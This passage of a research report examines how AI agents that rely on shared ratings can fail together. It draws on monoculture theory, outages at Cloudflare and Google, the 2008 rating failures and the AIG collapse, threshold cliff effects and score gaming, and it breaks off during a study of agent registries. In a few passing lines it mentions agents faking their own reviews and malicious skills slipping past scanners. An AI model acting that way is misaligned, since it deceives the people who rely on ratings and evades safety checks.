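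These conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates if a ranking comes from adding normally distributed errors to the candidates' true values. But with 15 candidates and a distribution that produces more extreme errors, they can fail, and a firm can do better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, a fresh ranking gives the second firm no advantage.

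The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical cases are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's hire is worth about 0.551 if all use the shared ranking and 0.552 if none do. In a case with normally distributed errors, the total value is about 4% lower when all use the shared ranking. In the invented example the loss is 0.2%, and it arises only if the shared ranking puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, an agent whose rival uses the shared ranking prefers its own, and above it, both agents gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan also point out that the harm can be much worse if a candidate can have negative value, as a thief would, because the total value can then go from positive to negative.

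### Critics of the monoculture argument

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be in general. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) answered that for a wider version of the model, with any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. The best total that any choice of rankings could produce is never more than twice the total in an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by switching to a different ranking. No smaller limit holds in every case.

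The proof compares the candidate each firm hires in the best arrangement with the candidates that earlier firms take in the equilibrium. If at least half of the best total comes from candidates whom earlier firms have already taken, the equilibrium total includes those candidates and is therefore at least half of the best total. Otherwise, more than half of the best total comes from candidates who are still available when their firm's turn comes. A firm that switched to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement would then hire the same candidate as in that arrangement, or someone ranked higher on that list. In an equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be getting at least as much as these switches would give them, which is more than half of the best total.

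A factor of two still allows for losing half the value, though Kleinberg and colleagues call the result reassuring. The limit also assumes that no hire has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Both assumptions can fail for agents' ratings. For example, a dishonest supplier that has manipulated its score may rank above honest rivals most of the time, which violates the second assumption. If rankings can violate that assumption without limit, the loss has no limit either.

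Raghavan, who co-wrote the original theorem, has since become one of the main critics of broader claims about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine several objections, beginning with the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. They answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be jobless however firms rank them. The next firm can still hire a candidate the first one rejected, because the first firm has removed its favourite from the pool.

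Hedden and Raghavan accept that independent algorithms can make better choices collectively, but argue that one shared algorithm could combine all their information. They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, in which each firm saw a candidate's true value plus a random error. A shared score that averaged all the firms' estimates selected the best candidates. Separate estimates came a close second, and a shared score based on a single estimate was further behind. They doubt that combining every firm's estimate is always practical, since the shared rater would have to reproduce all the firms' work.

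Hedden and Raghavan's objections are strongest for hiring and weaker for many of the choices AI agents make. A firm that fills a job takes that candidate away from other firms, but 1,000 agents can all install the same malicious tool or all refuse the same legitimate one. They also don't have to install a fixed number of tools. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a candidate has a better chance with several algorithms if every firm hires anyone above a fixed threshold. They set this case aside because it would mean more jobs under several algorithms than under one. But many agents would use a score this way, accepting any tool that scores above a fixed threshold.

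Hedden and Raghavan also identify a drawback of sharing that applies directly to tools and services. Suppose 1,000 people choose one after another between two options, and each picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop choosing it and its record never recovers. When everyone sees the same record, one unlucky start is enough to leave everyone with the worse option. When people belong to separate groups with separate records, some groups may continue to choose the better one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, more groups meant fewer failures to identify the better option, and they proved that separate records do better whenever enough people choose. They say this is a strong reason to prefer several algorithms where any number of people can take the same option. They add that real platforms reduce the problem by sometimes showing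 users less proven options.

### How much agreement is too much

To estimate r, a researcher has to measure how often raters or agents make the same mistakes. Deciding whether they agree too much is harder, because it requires a baseline for how often independent raters would agree.

A simple baseline estimates how often two raters will agree from their accuracy alone. If each rates 80% of suppliers correctly and their errors are independent, they agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. But suppose half the suppliers are easy to judge, so each rater is right 95% of the time, and half are hard, so each is right 65% of the time. The raters are still right 80% of the time overall, but they now agree on 72.5% of suppliers without influencing each other. Someone using the baseline would mistake the extra 4.5 points for evidence of monoculture.

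Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed how much this choice matters for AI models. They reanalysed 72 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and 451 models' answers to another 11,994. Earlier studies had found that models agreed far more than their accuracy would predict. When Jo and colleagues allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

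The result also depends on which models the researchers include. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the excess agreement practically disappeared because, with no other models for comparison, the analysis treated the questions they all got wrong as hard. It reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. In the set of 451 models, however, the remaining agreement followed the models' developers and families better than it followed subject matter, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture.

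The baseline matters when choosing a remedy, but not when estimating how many agents could fail at once. Suppose that 99% of dishonest suppliers fool each agent's check 1% of the time, and the other 1% are so well disguised that they fool every check. Each agent still accepts about 2% of dishonest suppliers. Even if every agent runs its own check, the correlation between two agents' errors is about 0.5, and the number of agents fooled, out of 1,000, has a standard deviation of about 99. Measured against a baseline that allows for difficulty, the agents show no excess agreement, yet all 1,000 would accept a well-disguised supplier. Replacing a shared score with separate checks helps if the score caused the errors, but not if the supplier would have fooled every check anyway.

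### Two shared scores that failed

Two failures of automated systems show what happens when a shared score goes wrong. Neither involved AI agents.

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. A machine-learning model gives each request a bot score, which customers can use in rules that decide which requests to let through. Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which made a query return duplicate rows. The query generates a file listing the traits that the model uses to recognise bots, normally about 60. The duplicates pushed the list past the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, so the fault spread quickly.

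The company was moving customers from an older version of its traffic-handling software to a newer one. The newer version crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept traffic flowing but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers on the older version whose rules used the score to block bots turned away many legitimate visitors, while those whose rules did not use it noticed no problems.

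The older version therefore offers a rare comparison, because the faulty score was available to every customer but hurt only those who had hard-wired it into their rules. Cloudflare does not report how many customers that was. The crashes on the newer version did more visible damage, but they are evidence of the danger of shared infrastructure rather than of reliance on a rating. A score of zero also gave customers' rules no way to distinguish a definite bot from a broken scoring system. A rule that checked other evidence might have detected that a site's regular, logged-in users were all being scored as bots at the same time.

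Google had a similar failure on 31 January 2009. The company kept a list of websites known to install malicious software and showed the warning "This site may harm your computer" beside them in search results. According to Google's explanation, quoted in Gaither's *Los Angeles Times* blog post *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’*, someone had accidentally added "/" to the list. The software matched that character to every web address, so almost every search result worldwide carried the warning, and clicking on a result led to an error message.

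Google's updates reached users in stages. According to *Google confesses to human error* (Martin, 2009), the warnings began to appear between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. Pacific time and began to disappear between 7:10 and 7:25, so no user saw them for more than about 40 minutes. Google fixed the problem by restoring the previous version of the list.

In both failures, the scores were wrong about nearly everything they covered, which is worse than being wrong about one supplier, as in the example of 1,000 agents. An agent cannot avoid such an error by switching to another candidate, because every candidate has the same faulty score.

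A shared source can also be easier to repair. Hedden and Raghavan count being able to trace bad outcomes to a single algorithm as an advantage of monoculture. Google's quick correction supports this, but Cloudflare took longer. Its engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad versions of the file alternated. They replaced the faulty file at 14:30, about three hours after the errors began.

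### Top-rated mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008

The largest failure of shared ratings occurred in finance, among human investors and their institutions. When banks securitised mortgages, they divided each pool of loans into slices, and losses fell on the lowest slice first. The top slice lost money only if losses used up all the slices below it, so it could earn an AAA rating even if many borrowers were risky.

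The safety of the top slice depended on how correlated the defaults were, just as the number of agents that fail together depends on how correlated their failures are. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 200 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the average number is 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, and 200 defaults are practically impossible. If the correlation between defaults is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 69, and 200 defaults are only a little over two standard deviations above the average. When house prices fell across the United States, many borrowers got into trouble at once, and pools in different regions failed together.

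Banks also built collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pooled slices of other securities, often the riskier slices of mortgage pools. A CDO that held 100 such slices seemed diversified, but one fall in house prices could wipe out most of them. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

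Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006 and cut 73% to junk, at least ten notches lower, according to the 2011 final report of the commission that the US Congress set up to explain the crisis. If the rating errors had been independent, investors who held many AAA securities would have lost a little on a few of them. Instead, most of that year's AAA securities lost their rating, so holding more of them gave little protection.

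The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on rating agencies to judge risk. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that even a very large holding of top-rated mortgage bonds would not have "excited my attention". The commission wrote that policy makers and regulators thought risk "had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated".

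This is strong evidence that ratings can fail together on a huge scale, but weaker evidence that sharing the ratings caused the losses. The commission also blamed the housing bubble, weak regulation, heavy borrowing and dependence on overnight loans, and some of the damage came from holders who had to sell after downgrades. The way agencies earned their fees may also have inflated the grades. Investors who did their own analysis might also have assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide, and so made the same mistake without any ratings, which is the baseline problem again. But an AAA rating gave an investor like Citigroup a reason not to check the securities itself, which reduced the chance that anyone would find the mistake.

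### Evidence from AI agents

A search of research preprints found no incident in which AI agents failed together because they relied on the same rating, but it did not cover news reports, so one may have occurred. The malicious skills that spread through ClawHub in early 2026 are not an example, because the campaign began before the hub started scanning every skill.

The closest evidence comes from a simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), where 50 AI agents arranged truck deliveries with 20 carriers over 30 simulated days. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent ranked three carriers from a list that showed their prices and information about their reliability. If its first choice was full, the load went to the second, then the third. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity.

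On the first day, between 34 and 38 of the 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT chose the same one of the 20 carriers. Agents running on Claude and Gemini also chose that carrier more often than any other. The agents converged just as strongly when they saw the carriers' true reliability instead of the ratings, so the ratings were not the cause. The agents may simply have picked a good offer, but one carrier could not serve that many customers.

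Demand then spread out as the popular carrier became full and more expensive, and agents tried cheaper newcomers without ratings. Telling agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, the benefit they got from the market minus what they paid. Neither using models from three different companies nor shuffling the order of the carriers had a clear effect.

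For GPT and Gemini, concentration rose steeply when agents could see more than about ten carriers, while for Claude it stayed low at every list length. Ezaki and colleagues also tested a fixed rule with no AI model, in which all agents used the same carrier scores and chose the highest-scoring carrier. This rule concentrated demand even when lists were short. In this market, then, agents that mechanically followed one score would have crowded together with shorter lists than the language models did.

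The simulation measured how often agents made the same choice, not how often they made the same mistake. By design, a carrier's reliability affected only the information agents saw, not whether loads arrived, so no agent could lose anything by trusting a wrong rating. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate r for agents' errors.

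## Cliff effects at a rating threshold

A cliff effect occurs when a small change in a rating crosses a threshold and causes a large, abrupt change in behaviour. Agents that share a score can do harm together in this way even when the score is right. Suppose a tool gets slightly worse, the rater correctly lowers its score from 71 to 69, and every agent that requires at least 70 drops it the same day. None of them has misjudged the tool, but their combined reaction is out of proportion to its decline, and much of the harm falls on the tool's maker and on anyone who needs the maker to stay in business.

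Correlated failure requires a shared mistake but not a threshold. If a rater overstates a tool's score by 20 points and agents spend in proportion to the score, they all overspend, but nothing abrupt happens. A sudden mass exit isn't always a cliff effect. When a scanner finds that a skill steals passwords, every agent should drop it at once, because the finding is serious enough to justify that reaction.

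### A slip of two points

Suppose 1,000 agents can each spend up to $100 a day on the tool. The table shows their total daily spending before and after the slip under three rules. Under the graded rule, each agent spends $100 × (score − 50)/50.

| Rule | Spending at 71 | Spending at 69 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has a gate at 70 | $100,000 | $0 | 100% |
| Gates spread evenly from 60 to 80 | $55,000 | $45,000 | 18% |
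| Graded rule | $42,000 | $38,000 | about 10% |

When the thresholds are spread out, only the 100 agents with thresholds between 69 and 71 leave. The cliff therefore depends on how many agents share a threshold, as well as on their using thresholds at all.

The two-point difference may not reflect a change in the tool. Suppose the tool's true quality stays at 71 and the rater's readings vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 31% of readings then fall below 70. If each reading is independent, about 43% of updates move the tool across the gate, and each move removes or restores $100,000 a day of business. A tool with a true quality of 75 would read below 70 less than 1% of the time, so the gate is a hazard mainly for tools close to it. The gate also makes a couple of faked points very valuable to a maker stuck at 69.

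An individual operator has little reason to worry about this. The operator loses almost nothing by switching from a tool rated 69 to a rival rated 72, and doesn't bear the maker's losses when 999 others switch too.

### When a downgrade makes itself true

The tool's quality may also depend on who uses it, because customers provide bug reports and money for repairs, and a tool without them tends to fall out of date. Suppose a tool would score 60 if no agent used it and 80 if they all did, and every agent requires a score of at least 70. The agents would then be right to admit the tool if they all admit it, and right to exclude it if they all exclude it. Both situations are stable, and the rater is accurate in both.

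If a tool has a base score b, gains g points from being admitted, and needs a score of at least T to be admitted, then admission and exclusion are both stable whenever b < T ≤ b + g. With a threshold of 70 and a gain of 20, this covers every base score from 50 up to just under 70. If the gain grows in proportion to the share of agents using the tool, the tipping point for a tool with a base score of 60 is half of the agents, because 60 plus half of 20 is 70.

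The tool's outcome depends on its history. Suppose all the agents use it, and a bad month lowers its base score from 60 to 49. Its score falls from 80 to 69, the agents leave, and without them it falls to 49. The maker then fixes the fault and the base score returns to 60, but the agents stay away because 60 is below the gate. To win them back on its own, the maker has to raise the base score to 70, ten points higher than when every agent used the tool.

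Under the graded rule, the bad month would also end with spending at zero. But once the base score was back at 60, the agents would start spending again, at first $20,000 a day in total. That would raise the score, which would raise spending, until spending settled at about $33,000 a day and the score at about 67. Because that is the only stable outcome, a temporary fault would do no permanent damage.

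Manso (2011) models the same problem for companies that borrow in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*. A firm's income fluctuates, and it pays more interest when its rating falls. Its owners default once income drops so low that the firm is no longer worth keeping. The rating agency, which aims only to be accurate, sets the minimum income for each grade so that the grade matches the firm's true chance of default.

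If the agency demands more income for each grade, a firm with the same income gets a lower grade and pays more interest, so its owners choose to default sooner. This makes the firm more likely to default at any given income, so an accurate agency has to demand more income again. Manso proves that a game like this, where a tougher choice by one side makes a tougher choice right for the other, always has a mildest and a harshest equilibrium. In the mildest, which he calls soft, the agency gives high grades and the firm pays low interest and seldom defaults. In the harshest, which he calls tough, grades are low, interest is high and default comes early. The agency's grades are accurate in both. In his main numerical example, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the firm's asset value in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one.

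A small shock can move a firm from the soft equilibrium to the tough one. For example, a slight rise in interest rates across the economy can remove the soft equilibrium. The firm's rating then falls several notches, or the firm defaults immediately, although its own business has barely changed.

Rating-based interest does not always produce two equilibria. There is only one if the firm's income follows geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in which percentage changes are random and past shocks never fade, just as there is only one if interest is fixed. The numerical example with the 10% loss uses income that tends to return to a long-run average. Whether feedback can make a downgrade self-fulfilling therefore depends on the details of the case, as it does for the tool with the gate at 70.

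Manso also considers two competing agencies. If the firm's interest depends on the lower of its two ratings, only the tough equilibrium survives, because one agency toughening its grades is enough to raise the firm's interest. The firm then defaults sooner, and the more lenient agency's rating proves wrong. If interest depends on the higher rating, only the soft equilibrium survives. Manso cites a check of 50 bank loan contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. An agent that hires only candidates approved by every rater it consults is using the lowest rating. If a tool's quality depends on being used, this rule lets the harshest rater determine how good the tool becomes. Accepting any one rater's approval avoids this but rewards candidates for finding a lenient rater.

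The rating agencies knew about the circularity. Manso quotes a report that S&P published in December 2001, days after the collapse of Enron, an energy company with several rating triggers in its contracts. The report explained that S&P usually left a firm's triggers out of its rating, because "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". S&P revised this view in 2004. Moody's began testing in 2002 whether firms could survive if their triggers were set off, after a survey in which 87.5% of firms reported having some. Manso argues that a firm can fail such a test and still deserve its high rating, since it may be safe as long as nobody downgrades it.

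His paper is theoretical, but two empirical studies bear on it. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, ran laboratory investment games in which a firm's success depended partly on how many others invested. Ratings changed players' decisions mainly by changing their beliefs about other investors, not about the firm. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies are slower to downgrade a firm, and less likely to do so, when the downgrade would raise the firm's borrowing costs. Holding back a downgrade may spare the firm a self-fulfilling default, but it makes the rating less informative at the threshold most relying parties use.

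### AIG in September 2008

American International Group (AIG) was an insurance group with more than a trillion dollars in assets. One of its subsidiaries sold credit default swaps, contracts under which the seller compensates the buyer if a bond fails to pay. Regulators let banks hold less capital against a bond that a highly rated firm had insured, so customers who bought AIG's swaps for this reason were in effect buying the use of its rating. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016), a brief from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, reports that AIG had sold $379 billion of swaps to help customers lower their capital requirements by the end of 2007.

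Many of AIG's contracts required it to post collateral if its own rating fell. The agencies took away its AAA rating in 2005, and the Los Angeles Times' *Credit rating woes sent AIG spiraling* reports that this alone obliged it to post $1.16 billion. In August 2008, AIG told investors that a one-notch cut, to A-plus and its Moody's equivalent, would let the other parties demand up to about $13.3 billion more, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral* reports that AIG had already posted $16.5 billion by then, as the mortgage securities it had insured lost value.

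The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which Congress set up to monitor the government's financial rescues, gives the most detailed official account of what followed. On Friday 12 September, S&P warned that it might cut AIG's rating by up to three notches. That evening AIG's executives told the Federal Reserve that the parent company had $8 billion in cash, enough for about two weeks. They expected to have to pay out $18.6 billion within the next week if the agencies downgraded AIG.

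Over the weekend AIG failed to find private investors, while its estimate of the money it needed rose from $20 billion to more than $40 billion. Early on Monday 15 September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. That afternoon all three main agencies downgraded AIG. *September 2008*, the AIG chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, says that S&P cut AIG's rating by three notches and Moody's and Fitch by two, which was worse than expected. The Oversight Panel puts the resulting demands for collateral and payments to end contracts early at $20 billion. ProPublica puts the collateral alone at $14.5 billion.

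On Tuesday the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Officials eventually authorised a total of $182.3 billion in federal aid for AIG, according to *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

S&P's new grade for AIG was A-minus, still three notches above the bottom of investment grade. That is normally the rating of a sound company, but it was ruinous for AIG because of where its contracts had set their thresholds. S&P's stated reasons also illustrate the circularity in Manso's model. One was AIG's "reduced flexibility in meeting additional collateral needs", and the downgrade immediately increased those needs. Less than two months later, the agencies warned that they might downgrade AIG again because the rescue loan had left it with too much debt. The Oversight Panel counts that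 warning among the reasons the Treasury then put in its own money.

The downgrades were only part of AIG's problem. AIG had lost billions on mortgage securities, and the agencies were arguably too late in downgrading it rather than too harsh. Other creditors were also pulling out for reasons of their own. AIG had lent securities in exchange for cash, and on that Monday alone it paid $5.2 billion to borrowers who wanted their cash back. Two of its subsidiaries could no longer replace all their short-term loans. The downgrades seem to have affected when AIG ran out of money more than whether it would. But the timing mattered a great deal, because AIG planned to raise about $40 billion by selling businesses over the following six to twelve months.

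One cliff effect also led to others. As the FCIC's staff explained, downgrades of AIG and specialist bond insurers led to downgrades of the securities they had insured. Firms holding those securities then needed more capital, and money market funds that could hold only highly rated assets had to sell them into a falling market.

### Forced selling of downgraded bonds

It is hard to tell whether forced selling pushes bond prices down, because a price drop after a downgrade may only mean that investors have learned the borrower is weaker. The best evidence comes from American insurance companies, which report their trades and face much higher capital charges, or outright limits, on bonds below investment grade.

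*Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2009) examines 1,179 bonds that fell from investment grade to speculative grade between 2001 and 2005. Insurers held about 34% of investment-grade bonds but only 8% of speculative-grade bonds, so downgraded bonds needed new owners. In the first three weeks after the downgrade, the typical bond's price fell more than 11% beyond what movements in the wider market would explain. By the sixteenth week it had regained most of that loss. A price drop caused only by bad news should last, so the rebound suggests that sellers had accepted less than the bonds were worth.

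Two comparisons support this reading. Insurers with thinner capital were more likely to sell, and bonds held mostly by such insurers lost over 14% in five weeks, compared with less than 8% for bonds held by stronger insurers. Bonds that the agencies downgraded only as far as BBB-minus, the lowest investment-grade rating, showed no comparable rebound. These bonds had also received bad news, but no rule pushed their holders to sell. A later version of the paper by Ellul and colleagues adds that the price falls seemed larger when the insurance industry was in trouble and potential buyers were short of capital.

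Ambrose, Cai and Helwege (2010), in *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure*, disagree about the price. ("Fallen angels" are bonds that have lost their investment-grade rating.) They compared downgrades after which the company's shares reacted badly with downgrades that barely moved the shares because investors already knew the news. Insurers had the same regulatory reason to sell in both groups, and sold much faster than usual. But where the downgrade carried no news, the bond's price hardly moved. They attributed the rebounds mainly to news about the companies. In their account, dealers could absorb the bonds because they knew the insurers were selling to satisfy a rule rather than acting on new information.

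Both teams found that crossing the line makes insurers sell, but they disagree about how much it costs. The European Central Bank's *Understanding what happens when “angels fall”* (2020) is closer to Ambrose and colleagues for ordinary times. It found that the cost of insuring a company's debt usually rises well before the downgrade and only a little immediately afterwards. Investment funds cut their holdings around a fall to speculative grade but not around other downgrades. They don't all sell on the same day, because companies that compile bond indexes define investment grade differently, some by the average of three ratings and some by the lowest, and many funds may keep a bond for a while after it leaves their index. The ECB warns that these results may not hold if many companies fall at once, and some of the downgrades during the pandemic did leave bonds harder to trade.

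Soroushian describes how rating agencies began mass downgrades of mortgage securities in July 2007, which set off fire sales and a run on the short-term debt that financed those securities. The Financial Stability Board (2010) concluded that writing ratings into rules helped cause herding and cliff effects, and urged regulators to remove the ratings wherever they could.

### How agents might change the picture

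Agents differ from insurers and fund managers in ways that could make cliff effects worse or milder. The points below are inferred from the financial cases, not from evidence about agents.

Agents could leave faster. AIG had a weekend between the warning and the downgrade, and insurers sold their bonds over weeks. An agent that checks a score before every purchase would stop buying the first time it checked after the update.

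Agents could also abandon a downgraded tool together more often than bondholders sold together. Insurers varied in how much capital they had, and funds varied in how they defined investment grade, so only some holders had to sell at any one time. Agents built on the same framework may all use the threshold its developers supplied, because operators often leave defaults alone. When insurers sold, bond buyers with no such rule could step in, but a tool may have no one to replace the users it loses if every agent in the market has a threshold of 70. Under the Google DeepMind delegation proposal, the effect would also spread to a downgraded agent's subcontractors.

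A firm in trouble could also talk to people. In July 2008, AIG's chief executive discussed its condition with the rating agencies, which agreed to wait for a new business plan due on 25 September. The talks gave AIG several more weeks, though the crisis came before it could announce the plan. A tool maker whose customers are 1,000 unattended agents has nobody to call to explain that its score is within the margin of error of the threshold and that a fix is due tomorrow.

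However, rechecking can take an agent very little effort. In the example above, a tool with a true quality of 71 scored below 70 about 31% of the time. If the rater or the agents averaged 16 independent readings, the standard deviation would fall from 2 points to 0.5, and the average would be below 70 only about 2% of the time. Averaging reduces random error but not a flaw that affects every reading. Graded rules are also easier for agents to adopt than for insurers, since an operator can write one in a line of code, while an insurer has to wait for its regulator.

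An agent that drops a tool can also easily return to it the next day, whereas an insurer that sold a bond at an 11% discount has lost the money. A brief dip in a tool's rating is therefore less harmful, as long as the tool's quality does not depend on its users. If it does, the tool may have become worse by the time the agents return. Agents' cliffs are probably steeper than bond investors' but easier to avoid, and much depends on whether operators make the effort.

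### Recourse after a downgrade

A rated party has recourse if it can find out why its rating fell, challenge the decision before someone who can change it, and recover losses caused by a mistake. Companies with bad credit ratings have some informal versions of this. They can meet the analysts, they usually have ratings from more than one agency, and they can earn the grade back. Over a 20-year period, nearly a quarter of fallen angels (companies downgraded from investment grade) returned to investment grade and 12% defaulted, according to Moody's data cited by the ECB.

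Rating systems for agents are arriving before any comparable arrangement. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*, a 2026 commentary, describes a service that the credit bureau Experian launched in April. The service links an AI agent to a verified consumer and keeps a registry that continuously scores agents on their behaviour. The payments company Nuvei has also announced a registry with risk scores. Fastly, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, joined Experian's scheme in July and checks an agent's request before it reaches the merchant. If a check blocks the request, the merchant might never learn that it lost a customer, so it could not make an exception.

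According to the commentary, nobody in the industry has an answer for what an operator can do when a registry downgrades its agent. It notes that legislators took fifty years to put protections around credit bureaus that score people. It proposes that registries publish their methods and keep a permanent public log of downgrades, and that outsiders with no stake in the score decide disputes and pay for mistakes. The author's own company offers such a log, so the claim that nobody has an answer calls for some caution, but having someone other than the scorer decide disputes is still sensible.

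The speed of an appeal matters as much as its fairness. The tool in the first example loses $100,000 in sales for each day it spends below the gate, so an appeal that succeeds after 30 days does not recover the $3 million already lost unless someone also pays compensation.

A self-fulfilling downgrade is even harder to correct. Suppose a rater mistakenly gives 69 to the tool that scores 80 when agents use it. All the agents stop using it, and its quality falls until it deserves 60. When the maker finally gets a hearing, a careful new test returns 60, so correcting the original error does not help because the tool now belongs below the gate. It can recover only if at least half the agents break their own rule and use it for long enough while it is rated 60. Agents could instead keep using a tool while its maker appeals, but that would also give the makers of dangerous tools extra time.

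## How rated parties manipulate their own scores

A tool maker stuck at a score of 69 doesn't have to wait for an appeal. The maker can improve the tool or game the score, which means raising it without improving what it should measure. The theory of gaming comes mostly from work on school admissions, hiring and lending, but the best measurements come from a registry of AI agents.

### Gaming, improvement and error

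*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement. A rated party improves if its response to the rating raises the quality the rater cares about (Y), and games the rating if its response changes the rating (Ŷ) but not Y.

Their example is a company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source software, which anyone can help write. If contributing makes people better programmers, an applicant who contributes more to pass the screen has improved. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the same extra work raises the applicant's rating but not their skill.

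A rated party can game its score without lying. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) lists opening credit lines and making cosmetic edits to a résumé as gaming, alongside cheating on tests. An AI agent can game its ratings by accepting only easy jobs, which leaves its success rate accurate, or by fraud, such as writing its own reviews. Malicious agent skills have also got past the security scanners that check them.

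A score can also be wrong without manipulation, as when a noisy reading gives 69 to a tool whose true quality is 71. Such errors average out over more readings. Gaming instead pushes a score in the direction the rated party wants, and collecting more reviews does not correct this if the rated party writes them.

Raters would prefer rules that reward improvement. Miller and colleagues proved that designing such a rule is at least as hard as working out which measured traits cause quality and which only accompany it. They also showed that a rating based on a symptom of quality can still reward improvement, if improving is the easiest way to change the symptom. A translation agent's success rate is such a symptom. The agent can raise it by translating better or by posting fake reviews, so whether the rating rewards improvement depends largely on which takes less effort.

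### What a public threshold tells the rated party

Studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could use this to choose pupils, but once parents knew, some would buy many books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting the Contestant. Before the Jury applies it, the Contestant can change what the Jury will observe, at a cost that both of them know.

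The Contestant's best response is to do nothing if the rule already accepts it. Otherwise, the Contestant finds the cheapest change that would get it accepted, and makes that change only if it costs less than acceptance is worth.

Suppose that passing a gate set at 70 is worth $1,000 to a tool's maker and that each faked point costs $100. A maker whose tool scores 72 fakes nothing. A maker at 69 fakes one point, a maker at 61 fakes nine, and both stop at 70 because further points would earn them nothing. A maker at 59 would have to spend $1,100, which is more than passing is worth, so it does not try. The gate therefore admits every tool with a true score above 60.

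The Jury can anticipate this and raise the gate to 80. Then only makers whose tools have true scores above 70 find it worthwhile to reach the gate, so it admits the right tools again. But a maker whose tool has a true score of 72 has to spend $800 on faked points to gain the admission it already deserved.

This correction works only if faking is expensive. The gate has to rise by the value of passing divided by the cost of faking one point, which is 10 points in the example. If faking a point cost one cent, the gate would have to rise by 100,000 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

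Cheap gaming can also remove any reason to improve. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies rated parties that move up and down through several levels over time. Let c⁺ be the cost of one point of real improvement and c⁻ the cost of one faked point. Two numbers below 1, β and γ, describe how much the rated party cares about later periods and how much of an improvement lasts. The rated party never chooses to improve if

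(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻

wherever the rater puts the thresholds. If real improvement costs $100 a point and β and γ are both 0.9, the left side is $19. Faking at less than $19 a point then always wins. Repeated rating does help, because in a one-off rating any faked point cheaper than $100 would win.

Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping an operator's threshold secret is a reliable defense, since information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. According to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people who don't know the rule still try to improve their outcomes, for example by opening or closing credit cards before applying for a loan. Secrecy is even harder for an agent whose threshold is the published default of a popular framework.

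Hardt and colleagues instead design a classification rule that accounts for how hard each trait is to fake. They tested it on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer whose message links to malware can't remove the link without defeating the message's purpose, so the link is a good trait to use. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimates of how hard traits were to fake were wrong. Ratings of AI agents could apply the same idea by relying on something expensive to fake.

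### Feedback in the ERC-8004 registries

Xiong and colleagues released their study of ERC-8004 in June 2026 and revised it in October. They collected the identity and feedback records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026, and the files those records link to. They also collected data on payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a service per request. Of the 173,473 registered agents, 34,461 had received any feedback.

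They argue that an agent's average rating is a usable trust signal only under four conditions. The ratings in the average must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the average at will. Each rating must come from a real interaction between client and agent. Moving the average must cost more than the manipulator could gain. The registries met none of these conditions.

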